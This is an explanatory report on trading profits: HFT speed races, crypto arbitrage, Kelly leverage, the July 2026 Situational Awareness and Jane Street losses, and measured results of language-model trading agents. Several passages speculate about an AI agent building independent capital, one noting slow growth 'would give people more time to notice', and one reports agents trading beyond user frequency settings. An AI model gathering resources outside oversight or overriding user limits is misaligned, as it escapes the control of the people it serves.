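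These firms trade all over the world. A newcomer to one exchange could spend far less, but it would also have far less to win. The 16 firms together earned about 258,000 kronor a day from the 25 Swedish stocks, or roughly $8 million a year at the end-2014 exchange rate. A firm that already competes on speed in New York and London can use its software and engineers in Stockholm at little extra cost, while a newcomer has to pay for them out of whatever it can earn there.

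Money does not seem to be the only barrier. In the simplest version of the arms-race model, firms keep entering until spending on speed uses up the whole prize. Yet the five firms with public accounts kept between 27 and 65 per cent of their trading revenue as profit, partly because they also make money in other ways. Another reason, Baron and colleagues suggest, is that the necessary knowledge is hard to buy. Firms guard their methods closely, and contracts often stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor. An AI agent that could work out such methods itself would weaken that barrier, but would still need the connections and the place in the data centre.

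### High-frequency trading and narrower spreads

Defenders of HFT reply, correctly, that investors pay less to trade than they did when people on trading floors set the prices. Computerised market makers are a large part of the reason, because they can update thousands of quotes a second, hold smaller inventories and operate with fewer staff. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has clearly lowered costs, but note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the race reached microseconds.

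The Swedish data also suggest that HFT costs other investors little. HFT revenue was between 0.1 and 0.4 basis points of other investors' trading volume, depending on the period. Baron and colleagues estimate that an investor who accepted the quoted price paid more than ten times as much to cross half the spread.

The criticism and the reply make different comparisons, so the reply does not answer the criticism. Spreads are narrower than they would be with human market makers, but wider than they would be if computerised market makers did not have to fear the races. Market making and racing are also largely separate. In London, four of the six leading firms took five times as much liquidity in races as they supplied. An exchange could in principle keep the computerised market makers and remove the races.

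### What a language model could contribute

A language model that needs two seconds to reach a decision takes about 25,000 times as long as the average London race. Even if it were ten thousand times faster, it would need 200 microseconds, and half of the races were over within 46. Light travels only 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so a program running in a distant data centre would also lose, however quickly it reasoned.

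The model could still do useful work between races, which are nearly a minute apart in a typical FTSE 100 share. In that time, it could check which price movements had recently been worth trading on and change the thresholds in a fast program that then acts on its own. Overnight, it could redesign the chip that runs the program. HFT firms pay engineers well to do these tasks.

Because the profit goes to the fastest firm, a model that speeds up every firm's code equally doesn't change the ranking or who profits. An agent could help a leading firm stay ahead, but one trading alone through an ordinary broker would gain nothing from faster code because it wouldn't be competing on speed.

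An AI agent could still trade at high frequency without matching the fastest firms. Only about half of the Swedish firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and one in ten took about half a second. A firm that slow has to make its money from better forecasts or from managing its positions well, which is closer to what an AI agent might be good at. But the slower firms also earned less on average.

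### Arbitrage bots on blockchains

Cryptocurrency traders compete on speed in a similar way. On a decentralised exchange such as Uniswap, which runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a formula sets the price from the amounts of two currencies in a shared pool. The price changes only when somebody trades. If the price of ether jumps on a conventional exchange such as Binance, the pool still offers it at the old price, and no market maker is there to cancel the offer.

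Ethereum processes transactions in blocks, one every 12 seconds, so a microsecond matters much less than in London. The order within a block decides who gets the old price. Specialised businesses called block builders choose that order, so arbitrage bots bid for first place, and this competition uses up most of the winner's gain. If an opportunity is worth $10 and several bots can see it, they may bid $9 or more, and the winning bid goes to the builder and the validator who adds the block to the chain.

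A few firms also dominate arbitrage between centralised and decentralised crypto exchanges. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui, Thiery and Pai, 2025) estimates that 19 major operators extracted about $234 million from 7.2 million such trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or roughly $32 a trade. Three of them took three quarters of the total. Operators' profits also depended on how closely they worked with particular block builders, the businesses that order transactions, so good connections to these businesses give operators some of the advantage that microwave links give stock traders.

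Blockchains are nevertheless easier for an AI agent to enter than stock exchanges. If both sides of an arbitrage are on the same blockchain, the agent needs no broker and no place in a data centre. It may not need capital either, because it can borrow the money, trade and repay the loan within a single transaction that fails as a whole if the trade makes no profit. Twelve seconds may also be long enough for a language model to respond. But finding these price differences takes arithmetic, which simple bots already do very well, so reasoning gives the agent little advantage. For arbitrage against an exchange like Binance, the agent also needs an account there and money both there and on the blockchain.

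### Taking away the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the example, the futures price would usually change well before the end of the interval, giving the market maker time to cancel. If it didn't cancel, the three buyers would outbid one another, and the price would rise towards $20.25. A 10-microsecond advantage would matter only if the news arrived in one particular 10-microsecond window before the auction closed, which would happen about once in 10,000 times.

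Theory suggests this would work, at least in part. In Haas, Khapko and Zoican's model (*Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, 2021), batch auctions reduce the profits fast traders make from their information. Faster trading can even help investors, because more arbitrageurs get their orders in before each auction closes and then have to compete on price.

There is less evidence from real markets. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, which shows that a large stock market can operate this way. It switched to continuous trading in March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting markets, so it is hard to tell from a simple before-and-after comparison how the switch affected trading costs.

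More exchanges have tried speed bumps, short deliberate delays. A speed bump has to give waiting orders some protection that incoming orders do not get, because if every message were delayed equally, the firm that was first would still be first. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but its own computer can reprice certain waiting orders without that delay. In the example, such an order could move away from $20.15 before the buyers' orders arrived.

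Other versions let market makers cancel while everyone else waits, which can shift the problem to other exchanges. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds and exempted certain large orders that supply quotes. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that market makers on Alpha suffered less adverse selection after the change, while those on other Canadian exchanges suffered more. A trader who wanted more shares than one exchange offered would buy on several, and market makers on Alpha could see her trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes during the delay.

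Regulators have not agreed on a common approach to such delays, and the firms that win races have good reason to oppose changes that would end those races. Most large stock markets still trade continuously, and traders can profit from being first.

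## How trading profits compound, and what stops them

Races to trade on outdated quotes are worth roughly $5 billion a year across all the world's stock exchanges. Jane Street, a New York trading firm with 3,500 employees, took in about eight times as much in 2025. It trades bonds, options, commodities and currencies as well as shares, and part of its income comes from having enough money of its own to hold large positions for weeks or months.

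### The firms that have accumulated most

Jane Street and its main rivals, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, are private, so most of what outsiders know about their results comes from confidential documents and unnamed insiders. Anirban Sen of Reuters reported the 2025 figures for all three in April 2026. Virtu, a smaller competitor, is publicly traded and publishes its accounts.

| Firm | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 |
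|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $17.8 billion in the first half |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $15 billion in the first nine months |
| Virtu | $0.8 billion in the third quarter | $2.3 billion in the first half |

The first three rows show trading revenue, and Virtu's row shows total revenue. The nine-month figure for Citadel Securities comes from 东方财富网's *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元* (2026), a bulletin on a Chinese financial website. Virtu's figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from FX News Group's *Virtu registers 16.7% Y/Y increase in Q3 2025 revenues*.

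The firms keep a large share of this money. Hudson River made a profit of about $4.2 billion on revenue of $6.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue*). In the second quarter it made $7.4 billion on $11.4 billion (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*). It kept about 65 cents of each dollar of revenue in both quarters. Citadel Securities kept 45 cents in the second quarter, judging by the figures in Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, and Virtu kept 24 cents (Chmiel, 2026, *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips as Costs Rise*).

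Prices swung widely in those months, partly because of the war in Iran and partly because of AI stocks. Market makers tend to earn more when prices swing, so the figures are a poor guide to a normal year.

They also include money that has little to do with fast trading, because Jane Street counts gains on its long-term investments as trading revenue. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) puts those gains at about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, most of it from a stake in the AI company Anthropic. Jane Street brought in $15.5 billion the next quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), which also mentions the rising value of private stakes but doesn't say how much they added.

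### What the profits pay for

Suppose an investor wants to sell $200 million of a bond fund at once. A firm with enough capital can buy the whole block at 20 basis points below the market price, sell it over several days and earn up to $400,000 for taking the risk that the price drops while it sells. A firm with $5 million cannot buy the block, however fast its programs are. Retained profits let a firm bid for larger blocks, hold them for longer and survive worse losses.

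Who can withdraw the capital also matters. Jane Street has no outside investors, and Sen notes that this lets it hold positions until the risk pays off. A hedge fund whose investors can withdraw their money may have to sell at a bad time.

Virtu's trading capital grew from $2 billion to $3.4 billion in the year to mid-2026, through retained earnings and a larger loan. Over that year it earned an average of $10.4 million a day in trading income after direct costs, according to Quartr's *Virtu Financial (VIRT) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. That is about $2.6 billion a year, or nearly a dollar for every dollar of capital.

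Capital is useful to these firms only alongside skilled staff and computing systems that take years to build. Jane Street's revenue per employee was about $11 million in 2025, and firms pay heavily for people that productive. Virtu plans to hire aggressively in research, trading and engineering, and its operating expenses rose almost 30 per cent in a year, faster than its revenue. Hudson River's head of AI, Iain Dunning, expects the firm's computing capacity to grow dramatically in 2027. All of these firms also pay for market data and fast connections to exchanges.

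Trading firms also need credit. In August 2026, Jane Street issued $14.6 billion of bonds, and large investment managers including Pimco, Capital Group and Fidelity bought them. An AI agent would have to find lenders too.

### Jane Street's bad month

The buyers of those bonds had just learned that Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, more than Citadel Securities took in during all of 2025. It was the firm's first losing month since 2016. An earlier report, *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026), linked the entire loss to a stake in one hedge fund. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) gives a fuller account, attributing only part of the loss to the fund and another part to bad bets on Asian shares.

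Jane Street usually holds put options, which give the owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, as protection against a fall in the market. But according to Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn July*, these worked badly because prices slid over several weeks instead of crashing. Suppose a firm buys a one-week option each Monday to sell a share at 10 per cent below its current price. If the share falls 9 per cent a week for four weeks, it loses nearly a third of its value, but none of the four options pays anything.

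After July, Jane Street's revenue for the year was about 25 per cent below its late-June peak. If a $15 billion loss caused that drop, the peak was about $60 billion. The firm could absorb its worst month in a decade because it had earned about four times as much in the previous six months. It then cut the positions that had lost money. A partner, Turner Batty, told employees that the firm's short-term strategies seemed "more profitable than ever". Its small, repeated trades had stayed profitable while its large, longer-term positions lost money.

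### Why a bigger account earns a lower return

In Kyle's model, the price moves in proportion to the size of the order. In real markets, the price impact of a large order grows more slowly than that, roughly with the square root of its size. Traders commonly estimate it like this:

price impact ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the value traded in the share each day. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The rule began as an observation, and theorists still disagree about why it holds. In *Does the Square-Root Price Impact Law Hold Universally?* (2025), Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested it on orders from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found an exponent very close to one half.

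For example, a trader might have a forecast worth 30 basis points on a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent and $100 million of trading a day. The formula approximates her cost per dollar of getting in and out of the position.

| Order | Share of the day's trading | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 2 basis points | $28 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 6 basis points | $237 |
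| $1 million | 1% | 20 basis points | $1,000 |
| $2.25 million | 2.25% | 30 basis points | $0 |

She can expect to make at most $1,000, on a $1 million order. That order is 100 times the size of the smallest one but earns only 36 times as much.

As in Kyle's model, she can get around this limit by trading other shares. If she finds equally good forecasts for 100 unrelated shares every day, she would earn about $700,000 a year on $1 million, a return of about 70 per cent. With the same forecasts, she can use $100 million and earn about $25 million a year, but her return falls to about 25 per cent.

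Better forecasts raise the limit greatly. If her forecast is worth 60 basis points instead of 30, her best order is $4 million and her expected profit is $8,000, eight times as much. An AI agent that predicted prices much better than other traders could therefore trade far larger amounts profitably and earn a higher return on them. This assumes that nobody detects the agent's orders and trades ahead of them, an assumption that becomes less likely to hold as the orders get bigger.

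The largest firms are already big enough for these limits to matter. Citadel Securities trades nearly 25 per cent of the daily volume in US shares, as its president, Jim Esposito, told clients in *Evolving Our Equities Franchise* (2025). It cannot grow tenfold in that market. In the same letter, he announced a new business serving institutional investors through human brokers, so the firm is looking for growth elsewhere. Virtu also shows signs of these limits. Its capital grew by 70 per cent in a year, but its second-quarter trading income was only 26 per cent higher than a year before. This is a rough indication, because some of the new capital may not have been in use yet.

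### Edges that wear out

Capacity also shrinks as other traders learn the same strategy. To measure this, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff collected 97 patterns that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns (*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, 2016). One was momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months.

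For each pattern, they compared returns in three periods: the years the original paper studied, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Average returns were 26 per cent lower in the second period than in the first, and 58 per cent lower in the third. At those rates, a pattern that earned 1 per cent a month in the original data would earn 0.74 per cent in the second period and 0.42 per cent in the third.

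The first drop is a rough estimate of how much of the original result was luck, since few traders could have read the paper yet. The further drop of 32 percentage points probably reflects investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns held up better in shares that were costly or risky to trade, which supports this explanation but also means the remaining return is hard to collect.

Language models are trained on the papers, so an agent can easily assemble a strategy from them, but it would start with less than half the return they describe. An edge that keeps fading also has a limited total value. If a strategy earns $25 million this year and its profit halves every year, it will never earn more than $50 million in total. Trading firms employ so many researchers partly because they have to keep replacing old strategies. An AI agent that did this research cheaply could have an advantage,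 as long as its rivals didn't have the same agent.

### How much to bet

A trader with a lasting edge can still lose everything by betting too much. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out a rule, now called the Kelly criterion, for the bet size that makes capital grow fastest in the long run when the edge is known.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bet on it pays even money. A gambler who bets her whole account on heads each time maximises her expected wealth, because every bet adds an average of 20 per cent. But one tail loses her everything, and the chance of ten heads in a row is only 0.6 per cent, so her high expected wealth comes from the rare case in which she never loses.

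Under Kelly's rule, she bets 20 per cent of her account each time, the difference between her chances of winning and losing. After 100 tosses with the expected 60 heads, she has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, times her starting money. If she bets 40 per cent each time, the same 60 heads leave her with about a fifth less than she started with, even though the coin favours her.

The same thing happens with leverage. An account that gains 10 per cent and then loses 10 per cent ends up 1 per cent down, and one that gains and loses 20 per cent ends up 4 per cent down. Doubling the swings quadruples the damage. For a portfolio with an expected return of μ above the cash rate and a volatility of σ, the typical growth rate above cash with leverage L is:

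g = Lμ − ½L²σ²

The first term grows in proportion to leverage and the second with its square, so growth rises, peaks and then falls. The best leverage is:

L = μ / σ²

and the growth rate at that leverage is:

g = μ² / 2σ²

Since μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio, the fastest possible growth rate is half the squared Sharpe ratio.

*Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) applies this to an imaginary fund that holds a few AI stocks. Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, generously assumes an edge of 40 per cent a year over cash and a volatility of 50 per cent. The best leverage is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6. The growth rate is 0.16/0.50, or 0.32 a year with continuous compounding, or about 17 per cent in half a year.

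| Leverage | Typical result in half a year |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | +13% |
| 1.6 | +17% |
| 3.2 | 0% |
| 4 | −18% |

An account that bets exactly twice the Kelly amount swings wildly but has no tendency to grow or shrink relative to cash. With larger bets, it shrinks towards zero. Brown writes that betting twice the Kelly amount or more guarantees losing everything, which is slightly too strong.

Even with the best leverage, which Kelly's rule gives, an account in this model has a 50 per cent chance of falling to half its starting value at some point. Half that leverage cuts the chance to 12.5 per cent, and the account grows three quarters as fast. Real traders have another reason to bet less, because they don't know their true edge. If the fund's edge is 20 per cent instead of 40, the right leverage is 0.8, so a manager who uses 1.6 is betting twice the Kelly amount and should expect no growth.

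At a growth rate of 0.32 a year, $10,000 becomes $1 billion in about 36 years. The account has to grow 100,000-fold, and the natural logarithm of 100,000 (11.5) divided by 0.32 is 36. Interest on cash would shorten this by a few years.

Running costs could stop an AI agent's capital from growing at all. An agent that spends $10 a day on model calls and data spends $3,650 a year. If its capital typically grows by about 32% a year, $10,000 would gain only about $3,200, so the agent would need roughly $11,400 to break even.

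### When growth becomes a straight line

The formula seems to imply far faster growth for traders with high Sharpe ratios. The imaginary trader who made ten unrelated bets a day had a ratio of 5, so her capital could grow at a rate of 12.5 a year and turn $10,000 into $1 billion in 11 months. Some Swedish HFT firms had ratios of 11, at which the same growth would take about ten weeks.

In practice, profits don't compound like this. The trader with ten bets a day would need leverage of 200, which no ordinary stockbroker would give her, and a fall of half a per cent in her portfolio would then wipe her out. Her strategy's capacity is also limited, whereas Kelly's formula assumes that she can put any amount of money into it at the same return.

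If she starts the strategy with 100 shares with $10,000, reinvests everything and borrows nothing, she reaches $100 million in about 15 years. She is then earning $25 million a year, and putting more money into the strategy would reduce her profit. Her profit therefore stays at $25 million a year, and she needs 36 more years to reach $1 billion.

Her Sharpe ratio at full size is still about 8. By Kelly's formula, she would grow from $100 million to $1 billion in less than a month. Leverage would get her to $100 million sooner, but it could not raise her profit above $25 million a year. A very high Sharpe ratio is usually a sign of many small, quick trades, which tend to have little capacity. Even the Swedish HFT firm at the 90th percentile of revenue earned only about $2 million a year from the 25 stocks in the study.

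Renaissance Technologies, the firm of the mathematician Jim Simons, ran into this limit with its Medallion fund, the most successful trading fund on record. Bradford Cornell calculates in *Medallion Fund* (2020) that the fund's compound return was 63 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $100 would have grown to about $400 million over that period, and $10 billion would have passed $1 trillion within ten years.

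Renaissance did not let the profits in its Medallion fund compound indefinitely. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) describes how the fund's managers found that trades above a certain size moved prices against them. They stopped accepting new outside money in 1993, later bought out the remaining outside investors, and kept the fund at around $10 billion for years by paying out its profits. Renaissance opened other funds for outsiders, which hold positions for longer and can invest more money, but their returns have been much lower.

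Total trading profits can become large even if they grow only linearly. By Zuckerman's count, Medallion made more than $100 billion in trading profits over those three decades, and its owners could invest the money in other things. An AI agent with a limited strategy could put its profits into an index fund and let them grow with the market. It would become rich slowly, which would give people more time to notice.

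### Situational Awareness

Situational Awareness, the hedge fund behind part of Jane Street's loss, tried to grow much faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 and named it after his essay arguing that human-level AI could come sooner than most people expected. The fund made a very large bet on a particular understanding of AI. People ran it and used Anthropic's model Claude for research, so it was not an AI agent trading for itself.

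Duprey (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the fund started with about $225 million, some of it from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Within about two years it had gained more than 1,000 per cent and held well over $20 billion. Those gains alone would have turned the original $225 million into about $2.5 billion, so most of the $20 billion must have come from money that investors added later, attracted by the fund's success, and from the profits on that money.

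The fund's bets were few and closely related. According to *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), the fund held about $11 billion of two memory-chip makers, Micron and SanDisk, at the end of June 2026 and had reduced its bets against other chip companies. Those bets might have offset some of its losses if the whole industry fell. Duprey puts the fund's leverage at up to four times.

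Leverage that high can force a fund to sell even after a modest loss. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and $300 of loans, all invested in shares. If the shares fall 10 per cent, they are worth $360. The fund still owes $300, so its own money has shrunk to $60 and its leverage has risen from four to six. Its lenders may then make a margin call, a demand to put in more money or reduce the loan. To get back to a leverage of four, the fund has to sell $120 of shares, a third of what it holds. If its holding is large relative to the number of shares traded each day, those sales push the price down further and may lead to another margin call.

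On July 24, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had returned 439 per cent after fees in the first half of the year, and suggested it was a good time to add money. AI stocks were already falling. Micron lost 29 per cent over the month and SanDisk 47 per cent, and the fund received margin calls. Six days after the letter, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm. Brown says the holdings were once worth an estimated $16 billion.

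Citadel paid about 10 per cent less than the market price. Its main fund, Wellington, was up about 0.45 per cent for July before the deal and finished the month up 5.9 per cent, mostly because of that discount. Citadel had itself been in this kind of trouble in 2008, when its two largest funds lost about half their value. They survived largely because investors could not withdraw their money. Brown credits Citadel's later success to central risk limits and thousands of separate positions, and says the firm probably uses more leverage in total than Situational Awareness did.

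The fund lost 67 per cent in July, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*, which also warns that many reports confuse the fund's assets with the larger positions it held with borrowed money. An investor who earned the full 439 per cent and then lost 67 per cent would still be up 78 per cent for the year. Jane Street said its own stake was roughly flat, which would require a loss of 81 per cent unless it had different terms or added money during the year. Anyone who first invested at the end of June lost about two thirds.

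Situational Awareness still exists as a private investment firm. Its largest remaining asset was a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, which it could keep because nobody had lent against it. Banks would not accept the shares as security because Anthropic was not yet listed and its shares were hard to sell or price. The fund still spends about $18 million a year on Claude.

### Being right and being ruined

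Brown reads the 439 per cent return as a sign of excessive risk. In his example, a fund with the best possible leverage would double its money in half a year about once every three years, but would gain 439 per cent less than once in a century, a chance of about 0.35 per cent in any one half-year. With leverage of four, the same formulas put that chance at about 9 per cent, even though the typical fund would lose 18 per cent. An investor who sees such a return should therefore suspect too much leverage before great skill.

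Even if the fund's edge was much larger than 40 per cent, it was probably not large enough to make 439 per cent a typical half-year with ideal leverage. That would have required a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6, which traders with many independent bets sometimes reach but which is hard to believe for a fund with about a dozen stocks that rose and fell together. Brown also concludes that nobody at the fund had the job of limiting its leverage, but he infers this from its size (20 employees, including seven investment professionals), which is weak evidence about who did what.

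The fund may well have been right about the demand for AI hardware. Duprey notes that profits at SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, rose 632 per cent, and revenue at the data-centre company Nebius rose 571 per cent. Their shares still fell by between 27 and 51 per cent in a month. Share prices already reflected expectations of high growth, and a leveraged fund has to survive every fall that comes before its forecast proves right. AI stocks rallied after the sale, when Citadel owned the shares.

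Funds that took less risk got through the same month. An index of technology hedge funds fell 7 per cent in July, its worst month since 2008, but was still up 10.2 per cent for the year, according to Family Wealth Report's *July Proves A Chilly Month For Tech Hedge Funds* (2026). Small investors made the same mistake as Situational Awareness. South Korean margin loans reached a record 38 trillion won in June as people borrowed to buy shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, and many faced margin calls in the same week as the fund.

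Aschenbrenner had said in a June 2024 interview that the first priority when betting on AI was to avoid a blow-up, but knowing about the danger did not prevent it. An AI agent could follow a strict rule on bet size more reliably than an excited fund manager, but the rule would help only if it used a realistic estimate of the agent's edge. If the estimate were too high, the agent would consistently bet too much.

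An agent's principal might also encourage it to take too much risk. Suppose 1,000 agents, each with Brown's 40 per cent edge, make unrelated bets at a leverage of four. In half a year, about 90 gain 439 per cent or more, while about 360 lose more than half their money. Principals who judge agents by recent profit would give more money to the 90, although both groups take the same risks. If all 1,000 were copies of one model and held the same AI stocks, they would all do well at the same time and then all face margin calls at the same time. An agent with independent resources would be in a worse position after such a loss than Situational Awareness was, because it would have no investors to ask for more money.

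## What language-model agents have earned trading stocks and crypto

In most public trials so far, language-model agents have lost money or earned less than they would have by buying the same assets and holding them. Some have beaten the market for a few weeks or months, which is too short to show skill. Many of the more impressive results come from back-tests, which calculate what a trading strategy would have earned at past prices.

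### Why back-tests flatter language models

A back-test is a useful but imperfect check on a fixed trading rule. Back-tests of language models have a further problem, because the training data may include what happened in the test period. If that data included reports that energy shares did well in 2022, a back-test on 2022 partly measures the model's memory.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna remembers about past share prices. Given only a company's name and a 20-day period in 2022, the model got the direction of the share price right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, but for periods after its training data ended it fell to 0.25, which could be chance. In a separate test, showing the model real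 company names did not improve its forecasts, so it may not use this memory when it trades, though a different prompt might bring it out.

Mistakes about the timing of news can matter even more. Suppose a company publishes its results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. A back-test that matches news to prices by date lets the strategy buy at the 16:00 price, before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule on headlines from 2026. The rule bought a stock for a day when the company beat expectations or raised its forecast, and sold it short when the company missed expectations or cut its forecast. It earned 32 basis points a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 6.7 basis points a trade when he released each headline at its actual time and traded at the next opening.

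The choice of shares can also build hindsight into a test. Wang's test uses 56 of the largest US companies in 2026, but nobody in 2020 knew which companies those would be. Equal investments in all of them would have gained 40.1 per cent in 2020, compared with 17.2 per cent for a fund tracking the S&P 500.

Finally, many back-tests leave out trading costs. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines slightly predicted the next day's returns, but a strategy based on them would have replaced 82 per cent of its top-rated shares every day. A cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the profit.

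### A stricter back-test

Wang's main test avoids most of these errors. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, traded the 56 shares through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. Each started with $100,000, made decisions once a week and paid realistic costs. Some runs hid the names and dates from the models.

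The test splits each return into two parts. One is what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to broad styles, such as growth shares. The other, called alpha, is closer to a measure of skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but that is weak evidence by itself, because a single run would need an alpha of about 14 per cent a year to stand out from chance. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.7 to +0.1, so a useful edge in this set-up is unlikely.

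All six models lost less than the market in 2022, on average, but only because they kept more than half of their money in cash. The same caution hurt them in 2020, when they had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14 per cent at its low in March and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A simple rule that followed price trends earned more than any agent in both 2020 and 2026.

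Reading the news did not seem to help either. Wang reran two of the models without headlines, and then with each company's headlines attached to a different company. Neither change measurably affected their returns. This is a poor sign for agents whose main advantage is supposed to be reading, though the test covered only large US companies, whose share prices react to news quickly. Chen and Pu's model did much better in similar shares when it searched the web every night and traded every day. Either the extra research or luck may explain the difference.

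### Real ether in 3,505 accounts

Back-tests cannot show how agents behave with real money and real users. The largest public record of such behavior comes from DX Research Group, which builds and runs platforms for AI trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the group's systems. The researchers have an interest in the results, but they report heavy losses and retract three of their earlier findings, which makes the figures more believable.

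The first system ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users deposited 4,984 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in 3,505 vaults, each controlled by one agent. All the agents used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3. Each agent could trade 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends almost entirely on their popularity, and chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. Users could change settings and write instructions but could not place trades themselves, according to the group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026).

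The agents paid 2.3 per cent in fees on each trade, so a coin had to rise by almost 5 per cent before they could sell it without a loss. The rules also eliminated the weakest coin from time to time.

Only 16.2 per cent of the vaults finished in profit, and the median vault returned 0.49 times the money put in. Yet users withdrew 92 per cent of all the ether they had deposited. These results could both be true if small vaults lost a much larger share of their deposits than large ones did.

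The agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same coin within an hour. Their portfolios became more alike as the trial went on. Thousands of copies of one model, all looking at the same 12 coins, would probably compete away most of any edge they shared.

### A second fleet, mostly on paper

The group's second system began on 8 June 2026, and its record runs to 15 August. Its agents traded perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts follow the price of an asset, have no expiry date and let traders use leverage. Users created more than 500 agents, with about 100 active at a time. Most of those ran on a newer model, Qwen3.7-plus. Most agents had paper accounts, which started with $10,000 of pretend money and traded at real prices.

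Barton and colleagues compared the agents with ordinary Hyperliquid traders over the last few days of the record:

| | AI agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on a rising price | 78% | 60% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The nine-point gap in the first row could be due to chance. The row includes 353 trades by the agents, which would make chance an unlikely explanation if those trades were independent. But trades made on the same day depend on the same price movements, and Barton and colleagues find that ignoring this makes the margin of error about 2.5 times too narrow. The gap in the share of accounts in profit is much wider, but the retail sample comes from a leaderboard, so it may include too many successful traders.

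By 26 July, the agents had lost a total of $217,000. They would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so most of the loss came from the trades themselves. Real trading would probably have gone worse, because the simulated exchange filled every order at the current price with no price impact and was slower than the real one to close losing positions.

Part of the problem was that the agents did not bet less when prices were more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six equal groups by the asset's recent volatility. Median leverage was five in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile group than in the calmest. Kelly's formula sets leverage by dividing expected return by the square of volatility, so for the same expected return, an agent that used a leverage of five in the calmest group should have used about 0.15 in the most volatile.

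Of the wildest positions, 4.3 per cent ended in liquidation, compared with 0.7 per cent of the calmest. In a liquidation, the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. Liquidations ended only 3.2 per cent of all positions but caused 74 per cent of gross losses.

A few lines of code could prevent many of these losses. In a paired comparison, positions did 39 basis points better when software automatically closed them after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. But none of the 16 exit rules tested made the agents profitable.

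### Settings, instructions and a choice of models

Barton and colleagues conclude that the software around the model shaped the agents' behaviour more than the strategies users wrote did. Users set risk from 1 to 5, and each step raised leverage by about 0.4. The layout of the data also affected what the agents bought. The software listed only the three assets that had risen most, and the agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth.

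Asking an agent to think about the danger did not help. When agents calculated how far the price could move before a liquidation, they later had more liquidations than agents that did not (5.8 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent). They may have done the calculation mainly when they were about to take a large risk.

The conclusion about written strategies needs qualifying because agents in the two systems treated them differently. In the first system, agents usually followed the settings when these conflicted with the user's instructions. In the second, agents often traded more than the frequency setting allowed because the written strategy called for it. When a user specified leverage in the text, the agent usually stayed close to it. A setting may therefore not be a firm limit, even on a platform designed to give users control.

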